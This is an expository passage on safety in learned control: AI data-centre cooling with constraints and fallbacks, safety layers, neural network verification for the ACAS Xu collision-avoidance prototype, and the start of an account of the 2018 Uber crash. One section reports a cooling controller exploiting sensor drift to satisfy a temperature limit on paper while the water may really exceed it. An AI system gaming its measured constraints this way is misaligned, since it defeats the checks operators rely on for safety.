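At first, Google used machine learning to give advice on data-centre cooling. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system built with DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014. The system used a group of neural networks, trained on past readings from thousands of sensors, to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

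In tests at a live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This reduced the PUE overhead, meaning all the energy that does not go to the computers, by 15%. Suppose an efficient site uses 100 megawatts (MW) for its computers and 12 MW for everything else, including 4.5 MW for cooling. Cutting the power used for cooling by 40% saves 1.8 MW, which is 15% of the overhead but only 1.6% of the site's electricity.

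The data-centre operators then asked for more automation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they said they had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more machines, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore removed the step in which a person approved each action. In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018), DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman said that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used an autonomous industrial control system at this scale before.

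### The five-minute control cycle

Gamble and Gao describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes, or 288 times a day:

1. The system, which runs in the cloud, collects a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling plant.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. There are billions of possible actions.
3. The system estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence.
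4. It checks the rest against a list of safety constraints written by the operators, and picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. The local control system at the data centre checks the chosen action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

Software also monitors the plant continuously. If the AI breaks a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, smoothly enough to avoid sudden changes in the commands sent to equipment. Operators can switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

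The two checks protect against different faults. The local check can stop a bad command even if the cloud software has a bug or an outdated list of constraints. But if both checks rely on the same faulty thermometer, they can both approve an action that makes the building too hot.

The savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, measured against the plants' past efficiency. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional data, though a comparison with the past cannot rule out other causes. They had restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. They describe the system as safe and dependable, but do not report how often a check blocked an action or the conventional rules had to take over. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the safety came from the networks and how much from the protections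 around them.

### Three hours of cautious exploration

Controlling a cooling system requires knowing what each action does, and normal operation may not reveal this. Another Google team dealt with this problem on a data centre's server floor, where dozens of air-handling units each have a fan and a water valve. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018), the team let a learning system vary the fans and valves at random for three hours while the servers were running.

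This was safe exploration on real equipment. The researchers took a safe range for each control from past operation, and also limited how much a control could change in one step of 30 seconds. If u is a fan's current speed, its next speed was

max(u_min, min(u_max, u + v)),

where v is a random number between −Δ and Δ, and Δ is the largest change allowed. Suppose a fan may run at 40% to 90% of full speed and change by up to 5 points per step. If it is at 88% and the random change is +4, the formula sets it to 90%, not 92%. Three hours contain 360 such steps.

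The system used these data to learn a linear model in which temperatures and air pressures depend on recent readings, fan speeds, valve positions and the heat from the servers. It used the model to plan ahead, carried out only the first step, and planned again 30 seconds later with new readings, which limits the harm from an inaccurate prediction.

Lazic and colleagues compared this model with two others, running each for about a day. One had learned from a week of records of the old controllers, 56 times as much data as the first model used. The other had learned from three hours of data from a controller that always took the action that was best according to its current estimates. When temperature and pressure were close to their targets, the average cost of fan power and water was 110.2 units with the model trained on exploration data, 117.9 with the one trained on the week of records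 and 140.4 with the third.

The week of records was less useful because the old controllers had kept conditions steady. A model trained on data with little variation can predict well by assuming that nothing will change, without learning what the fans and valves do. Lazic and colleagues estimated that their method could save about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor, but said a precise figure would need longer experiments. The old controllers were still cheaper to run when the incoming water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded.

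The method needed little prior knowledge, but the safe range was an important part of it. For a plant without records, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually. They also note that a controller in long-term use may have to explore again to learn about rare conditions.

### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) is the fullest public account of the difficulties. It describes tests that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, and reports energy savings of about 9% at a university cooling plant and 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted three months. The learning system and Trane's conventional rules mostly alternated daily, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and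 demand for cooling. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the savings over an average plant might be larger.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these tests as reinforcement learning, but not the system in Google's data centres, for which it requires a public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, which is fairly good evidence that the two belong in the same category.

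Every five minutes the system generated up to 100,000 candidate actions. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each one and its effect on 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The system kept an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction of a quantity, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and u is the limit. With a limit of 45°F on the water temperature, an action with a prediction of 44.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 passes, since the sum is 44.7. An action with a prediction of 44.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6 fails, since the sum is 45.2.

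The system then usually chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, or about 14 times a day, it explored by choosing at random among promising actions that had passed the test. This is much safer than trying any action at random, if the predictions are roughly right.

#### A model that ignored its own actions

Trane's rules had produced less than a year of records, in which many settings never changed. So at first the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and other conditions, and their predictions often did not depend on the actions at all. Such predictions were useless for choosing between actions, but ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem because the predictions fitted the records well.

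Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one action at a time in the model's input and comparing the change in its prediction with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy when little cooling is needed. They then gave the networks fewer inputs, and sometimes accepted lower accuracy to get a better response to actions. To teach the model about the pumps, they discarded the old records and trained only on data from the learning system's own operation, even though they had about ten times as many old records.

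#### Constraints that nobody had written down

The final system had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measured quantities. It could always obey the constraints on actions, such as a maximum setting for a chiller, because it could check them before sending a command. Meeting the constraints on measured quantities depended on its predictions and the weather, so it could not guarantee that it would. Both the learning system and the old rules sometimes broke some of these, partly because people had set them too tightly.

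Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some constraints also conflicted, and when no action satisfied them all, the building went back to Trane's rules. It also went back to them if the system broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, and either company could switch the system off by hand. A Trane employee then had to flip a switch before the system could resume control.

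#### Sensors that drift

Temperature sensors gradually become inaccurate, and the learning system learned to use this. In one example, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The system found that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F in the pipe.

If the chiller's sensor is the inaccurate one, this saves energy at no risk. But if the sensor in the pipe reads 2°F too low, the water really is at 47°F and the constraint does not catch it. Recalibration can also cause trouble, because once a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, a setting of 47°F produces water at 47°F and the system has to learn the new relationship. Luo and colleagues retrained it every day, which shortens the delay but does not remove it.

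### The smallest correction that keeps a quantity under its limit

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced a "safety layer" that corrects the single action an agent proposes, if necessary, instead of searching through thousands of candidates. Data-centre cooling was one of the paper's motivating cases.

Let c be the current value of a quantity such as temperature, and C its limit. The method assumes that an action a changes the quantity by g·a over the next step, so the predicted value is c + g·a. If there are several controls, a and g are lists of numbers, and g·a is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A small neural network, trained on past data, estimates g from the current conditions.

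The agent proposes an action a₀. The safety layer looks for the permitted action closest to it, which means minimising

½‖a − a₀‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C.

If the proposal already satisfies the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit, because a larger correction would be unnecessary. The shortest way there is along g, the direction in which changes to the action affect the prediction most. The corrected action therefore has the form

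a = a₀ − λg

for some positive number λ. Putting this into c + g·a = C gives c + g·a₀ − λ(g·g) = C, and so

λ = (c + g·a₀ − C) / (g·g).

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, the layer sets λ to zero.

Suppose the temperature is 22.5 degrees, the limit is 24, and the action is how far the agent turns down the cooling. Each unit of action raises the temperature by 2 degrees over the next step. The agent proposes an action of 1, which would bring the temperature to 24.5. Then λ = 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, and the corrected action is 1 − 0.125 × 2 = 0.75. The predicted temperature is 22.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 24, which is at the limit.

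When there are two controls, the layer makes the larger change to the one with more effect. If g = (2, 1) and the agent proposes (1, 1), the prediction is 25.5. Then λ = 1.5 / 5 = 0.3, and the corrected action is (0.4, 0.7), which again gives 24.

#### What the safety layer needs in order to work

The result depends on the estimate of g. If each unit of action actually raises the temperature by 2.4 degrees, the corrected action of 0.75 leads to 24.3 degrees, which exceeds the limit. Giving the layer a stricter limit leaves a margin for this error. With a limit of 23.5 degrees instead of 24, the layer would reduce the action to 0.5, and the temperature would reach 23.7. The correction rule is fixed, but it relies on a learned prediction, so it offers a weaker guarantee than a hard limit such as a maximum pump speed.

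The simple formula also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time and that some action satisfies that limit. The conflicts in Luo and colleagues' buildings show that sometimes no such action exists. The method also covers only the next step, so it suits systems in which a dangerous trend can still be reversed in the next step or two.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which an agent steered a ball or a spaceship without leaving a permitted area. They chose these tasks because the ball's motion follows the same kind of equation as heat flow, and the spaceship's motion follows the same kind as pumped water. Across ten training runs per task, agents with the layer never left the permitted area. Agents that only lost points for approaching the boundary often crossed it, because an agent has to make a mistake many times before it learns from a penalty to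 stop.

The count of zero violations starts only after the layer has learned g. To collect the training data, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode whenever the agent broke a limit. A real plant would instead need old records or something like Lazic and colleagues' restricted exploration. Varied actions mattered here too, because the safety layer worked less well when the agent repeated one action throughout each episode, even though the predictions became more accurate.

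Later work on cooling suggests the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that first imitates an existing controller and then corrects unsafe actions. This method broke temperature limits far less often than one based on penalties. Other researchers depend less on data by replacing the learned estimate of g with equations from thermodynamics.

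### Does cooling contradict the 2016 argument?

Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration among their five problems, but acknowledged that engineers can often avoid the problem by programming a fixed response to each danger. A robot helicopter, for instance, can override its learned behaviour and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. They wrote that this works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. They doubted it would be feasible for a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, and concluded that such systems needed a more principled method.

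Data-centre cooling is more like the helicopter than the grid. The main dangers are high temperatures, wrong air or water pressures, and equipment that switches on and off too often. Sensors measure most of these directly. A temperature limit works whatever the cause, so the designers do not have to foresee every bug, broken valve or heatwave that could overheat a room. Conditions in a conventional data centre usually change slowly enough for another controller to take over, and the old rules already work as a fallback. Google's success with such limits is therefore consistent with the 2016 argument, which allowed for this case.

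Luo and colleagues' experience shows that the dangers were somewhat more numerous and less well known than this suggests. Even a cooling plant needed 83 constraints, and people discovered some of the problems only during operation. An incomplete list of constraints was acceptable because mistakes had mild consequences and people could correct the list the next day.

Limits work less well when a safe value for one quantity depends on many others. On a power grid, a line can be well below its own limit and still carry too much for the grid to survive the loss of another line. The N−1 rule covers such single failures, but not the thousands of possible pairs. Limits also can't help with a danger that no sensor measures, or with a harmful action that stays inside every limit. Handing control to a fallback is safe only if the fallback has time to act and can handle the conditions at the time of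 the handover.

Most cooling research avoids these harder conditions, so it provides little evidence on whether the "more principled" methods work there. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer is more general than a list of forbidden actions, because it can calculate a correction for an action nobody anticipated. But a person still has to choose which quantities to limit and set the limits.

### Industrial deployments in 2025 and 2026

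Learned control has since spread to other companies and other kinds of plant, though *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in large working data centres as still at an early stage. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a method that learns from existing records instead of by trial and error on the plant. In 2,000 hours of experiments at a working data centre, it saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy without violating any safety or operating constraint. By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a violation show with 95% confidence that violations happen less often than about once every 667 hours, or four weeks. That may be good enough for a cooling system with a reliable fallback, but it falls far short of the standard for life-critical equipment.

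A gas plant can do much more harm than a data centre's cooling system. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced in October that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Acid gases include hydrogen sulphide, which is highly poisonous. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. In early results, the process used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. The company reports that operators intervene less, but gives no figures on how often the safety functions intervened.

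*LC-Opt* (2025), which provides a simulator for liquid-cooled computers, proposes a similar gradual path. Developers would train an agent and its safety layer in simulation, test them with real control hardware, and then run the agent in "shadow mode" at a working data centre. There the agent would compute commands from live readings, but software would only record them and compare them with the existing controller's. The agent would then control a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode can reveal absurd commands without risk, but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to the agent's commands.

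The AI industry's computers are now making cooling harder to control, because thousands of processors working on one task can go from idle to full power within seconds. Conventional controllers take three to five minutes to respond because they respond only after the cooling liquid warms up, according to Phaidra (2026), a company run by Jim Gao, who worked on Google's cooling system. Phaidra's reinforcement-learning agent instead monitors the computers' power use and responds in under ten seconds. In tests on working clusters, it reduced temperature overshoot by 75 to 80%. Phaidra and the cloud company CoreWeave are extending it to CoreWeave's other liquid-cooled computers.

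Operators have traditionally kept the liquid colder than necessary, so that a sudden rise would do no harm. Phaidra expects them to use warmer liquid now that the agent keeps temperatures steadier. That would save energy, but it could make the conventional controller a less reliable fallback. Suppose the limit is 45°C and the conventional controller lets the temperature rise by 4 degrees when the load jumps. With the liquid at 40°C, the peak is 44°C. An agent that cuts the rise to 1 degree lets the operator run the liquid at 43°C with the same peak. But if the agent stops during a jump and the conventional controller takes over, the temperature reaches 47°C, which is over the limit. The processors would probably slow down to prevent damage, so the likely result is lost computing time.

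## Aircraft collision avoidance: what can be proved about a neural network

When two aircraft are on a collision course, there is far less time to switch to a fallback than in a data-centre cooling plant, so engineers need to know in advance what a learned component will do. Researchers used neural networks to build an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Those networks became one of the most popular test cases for proving how a neural network behaves.

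### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict (no turn is needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second. It chooses the advisory based on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The sixth is the time until the two aircraft are too close in height, and the seventh is the previous advisory.

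The original design uses no learning. Engineers divided the possible encounters into a grid and calculated a score for each advisory at each grid point, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the best score. Even after the engineers thinned out the grid, the table of scores held 600 million numbers, five for each of 120 million points, and took up more than 2 gigabytes.

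Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table of scores is too large for the older computers in certified aircraft. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so they looked for a replacement that would fit into 120 megabytes. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, and it needed only 2.4 megabytes. But running the network took 50 times as long as looking up the scores in the table, and the system may have to deal with up to 30 intruders within a second. So they trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are too close in height. Each calculation uses only one of the 45, which made the networks slightly faster than the table.

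A network can predict every score almost correctly and still give the wrong advice. If two advisories score 10.0 and 9.8 in the table and the network predicts 9.8 and 9.9, both errors are small, but the order has reversed. Julian and colleagues therefore set a heavier penalty during training for errors that pushed the scores towards such a reversal. With ordinary training, a network matched the table's advice in 72 to 74% of the states where that advice was to turn. The new penalty raised this to 90 to 94%.

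In ten million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. The difference is about 21 near mid-air collisions, which could well be chance. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table. Julian and colleagues pointed out that simulations can check millions of states but cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state.

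### A research prototype

The neural version remained a prototype. Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics would be unprecedented. The standards body RTCA published the performance standard for ACAS Xu in December 2020, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) write in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the operational system uses large certified lookup tables, not neural networks.

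Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the certified tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where the tables advise "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of those where they advise a turn. The comparison is not quite fair, because the certified tables have about 450 million grid points in total, while the networks were trained on an earlier table with 120 million. It still shows that a network can score well overall while doing poorly in the dangerous states, because most states need no turn.

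The original reason for using networks has also weakened. Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables into binary decision diagrams, which store a decision tree but keep only one copy of any part that repeats. Together, the five diagrams take up about 12 megabytes, and they give the same advisory as the tables at every grid point. However, they leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to combine its decisions when there are several intruders, so they work only for encounters with one intruder.

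### Why a property is hard to check

The networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(a, 0) and are either on or off, like the neurons in Venzke and colleagues' power-flow networks. Fixing the state of every unit turns the network into a set of linear equations, and standard software can then quickly check whether any input breaks a given rule.

Proving properties of a network is difficult because there are so many ways to fix the states of its units. Each ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 units. Each of these 300 units has two states, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Before 2017, specialised tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 such units in a single layer.

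Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that no trick is likely to remove this difficulty in general. Their proof uses ReLUs as logic gates. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. By combining such gates, anyone can turn a logic puzzle of a well-known type into a question about a network. A method that answered all questions about networks quickly would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly too, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. But this concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier.

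### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex is a program that looks for a counterexample, meaning an input that breaks the rule. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the rule. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear problems, by treating the input and the output of each unit as separate variables that may temporarily disagree. The search goes as follows:

1. If a variable is outside its permitted range, Reluplex moves it back and adjusts others to keep the equations true.
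2. If a unit's output is not max(a, 0), Reluplex changes the input or the output so that they match.
3. If the same unit has needed five such repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. Along the way, Reluplex calculates tighter ranges for the variables. If a unit's input turns out to be always positive, the unit must be on, and there is no need to split it. If a variable's range becomes empty, the current case is impossible.

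Katz and colleagues illustrate the search with a network of two units. It has one input x, its units compute p = max(x, 0) and q = max(−x, 0), and its output is y = p + q. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the question is whether y can be 0.5 or more. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. Since y is too small, Reluplex sets it to 0.5. Then y doesn't equal p + q, so Reluplex sets p to 0.5. That requires the first unit's input, x, to be 0.5 as well, so Reluplex raises x from 0 to 0.5. The other unit's input is then −0.5 and its output is 0. These values satisfy every constraint, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and Reluplex found it without splitting any unit into cases.

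#### A proof by hand

Proving that something never happens takes more work. An example is the claim that y never exceeds 1 in the same network. Each unit's output is at most 1, which only proves that y is at most 2. The next step is to split on the first unit.

- If the first unit is on, x is at least 0. Then −x is at most 0, so the second unit must be off. The output is y = x, which is at most 1.
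- If the first unit is off, x is at most 0, and p = 0. Then −x lies between 0 and 1, so q = −x. The output is y = −x, which is also at most 1.

These two cases cover all of the infinitely many values of x, so the claim is true even for values that nobody has tested. Two units have four combinations of on and off, but the proof needed only two cases, because fixing one unit settled the other. The same thing happens on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks, where Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the tighter ranges settled the rest.

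### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Reluplex solved each problem in at most 93 seconds. Of the other five solvers, the best solved three problems and two solved none.

They then tested ten properties the system should have. The times in the table are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

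| | Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold (lower is better) | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds | 7.8 |
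| 4 | The same if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away, but more slowly | 42 | Holds | 3.5 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50 |
| 7 | If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
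| 8 | If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Holds | 28 |
| 10 | If a fast intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 |

The total is about ten days of computing. Property 1 alone took 1.5 million splits, but that is a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

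The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. For that input, the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. The developers had already seen a discrepancy of this kind in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour that violated property 2 later turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may still favour turning even though the intruder is far away. In this case the fault was in the requirement, and people had to look at the counterexamples and decide whether they mattered.

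Reluplex can also prove that small changes in the inputs do not change the advice. For one test point, Reluplex took six seconds to prove this for changes of up to 0.01 in each of the five inputs, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. The larger range is ten times as wide for each input, so the region to check has 100,000 times the volume.

#### The same properties on the certified tables

Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the certified tables and concluded that several properties proved for the networks are false for the tables. The results conflict less than this suggests, because the properties checked were not always the ones proved. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which Boniol and colleagues' diagrams leave out, so these two could not be tested exactly as Katz and colleagues had stated them. Properties 5 and 7 fail on some tables, but only for previous advisories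 that the original properties did not cover. Property 8 holds on the table, which supports the view that its failure on the network was an error in the network.

When a sensible-sounding property is false for the certified table, engineers have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong, and this wider question remains open.

### What the theorems assume

Each of these results is a verification theorem of the kind that Russell and colleagues described, so it holds only where its assumptions do. Those assumptions can be much narrower than a description in words suggests. Property 5 is described as covering an intruder that approaches from the left at close range, but its formal version applies only when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and flying within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction.

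The theorem also applies to the numbers the network receives, not to the actual positions of the aircraft. If an intruder is 300 feet away but a faulty sensor reports 600 feet, the network could give any advice without contradicting the proof.

### One advisory and a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them, so a guarantee about one may be worth little. Under Property 3, for example, the network provably does not advise "clear of conflict", but in a situation where no advisory could help. The formal version requires the intruder to be 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft flying towards each other at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They close at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet within 0.93 seconds. In that time a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet, whereas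 a near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested whole encounters. They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once. Working backwards, they divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups and calculated where the aircraft in each group must have been one second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the later position, and repeated this second by second. If the search reached a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, it had found an encounter that begins safely and ends in a near-collision.

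Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before passing them to the networks, which made the number of cases finite. The search usually found a dangerous encounter in under a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also failed in that encounter. In one case the aircraft was already flying away from the intruder's path when the networks commanded a turn back into it.

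Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights and were getting closer, and only about seven ended in a near-collision. Those near-collisions all involved a slow aircraft, with a top speed of 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that the system was safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies only to the version with rounded inputs, under the same ideal assumptions. That version behaves much like a large lookup table, which they suggest could make it easier to certify. The unsafe encounters involved the prototype networks and are not direct evidence about the certified tables.

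### Rounding errors

Proofs about networks usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because 16,777,217 needs one more binary digit than the format can store. So (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 equals 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 equals 1. The order in which a program adds numbers can therefore change its result.

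Rounding can undermine a proof in two places. One is the verification program, which may make rounding errors and wrongly conclude that no counterexample exists. Reluplex rounded because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It checked its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

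The aircraft's computer also rounds numbers when it runs the network, so a score that the proof shows to be just below a threshold might be computed as just above it. A proof that leaves a margin larger than any possible rounding error avoids this problem, but somebody has to work out how large that error can be.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared their tools in an annual contest since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

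A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, scores nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. The time limits for all the questions in one set can total at most six hours, about half of what Reluplex needed for property 8 alone.

A program called α,β-CROWN won in 2026, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. It relies on graphics processors and on better estimates of what each unit can do. If a unit's input a lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, its output is never more than

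U × (a − L) / (U − L).

In the two-unit network, L is −1 and U is 1 for both units, so the formula gives p ≤ (x + 1) / 2 and q ≤ (1 − x) / 2. The right-hand sides add up to 1 for every x, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the earlier claim without splitting any unit. In larger networks such estimates are usually too loose to complete a proof on their own, so α,β-CROWN still splits some units, but it can discard many cases at once.

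The contest still includes the ACAS Xu networks, along with image classifiers and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. For an image classifier, the property to be proved is typically that its answer stays the same under tiny changes to one picture. That is a much narrower claim than a rule for every intruder in a region of the sky, so success on larger networks does not mean that tools can prove equally useful things about them. Contest scores do not measure this either, because the best tool on each set of problems gets 100 points however many it solved. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

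Two changes to the contest in 2026 bear on the limits of the ACAS Xu proofs. A new version of its language for writing properties can describe several networks, or repeated use of the same one, which is necessary for stating a property of a whole encounter. The organisers also changed how they handle rounding. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could claim a proof and another a counterexample to the same property, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that answers very close to a limit can still depend on the computer's arithmetic.

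### What aviation regulators ask for

Regulators are still writing aviation rules for learned components. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover two levels of use, AI that assists people and AI that works together with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to specific fields of aviation. Both levels involve a person, so a network that steered an unmanned aircraft without anyone's approval would probably need further rules.

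In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA lists the evidence it expects. A developer has to show that the system does its job safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the range of conditions for which it is intended. The evidence includes:

- written requirements, with verification and validation that the system meets them;
- tests of robustness;
- monitoring of performance;
- control over which version of the system is in use;
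- a clear link to the aircraft's overall safety assessment;
- controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on whether the data represent real conditions.

A declared operational domain specifies the conditions under which the developers' evidence applies, like the assumptions in a theorem. Monitoring can then detect when an aircraft leaves those conditions. A proof like those from Reluplex could serve as evidence that a network meets one requirement, but it would not show that the training data were representative or that the requirement was the right one.

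Manufacturers also need an agreed procedure for producing such evidence. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked on one since 2019. Its draft guideline, ED-324/ARP6983, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE opened the draft for comments in August 2025, when the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

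## Self-driving cars: the Tempe death of 2018 and the robotaxis that followed

ACAS Xu works from seven numbers that describe an encounter between aircraft, but a self-driving car has to use its sensors to identify what is on the road and predict where each thing will go next. Nobody can list every situation it will meet. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 5.6 seconds after its sensors had detected her.

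The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and video. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs the crash almost second by second.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. It had a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path. The prediction was based partly on a typical goal for the class, such as a vehicle following its lane, and partly on the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history.

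Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's tracking history. Suppose a person is 12 feet from the car's lane and walks towards it at 4 feet per second. The software can use several of her past positions to calculate her speed and predict that she will reach the lane in three seconds. If her class has just changed, it has only one position and can't calculate her speed, so it may predict that she will stay where she is.

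| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
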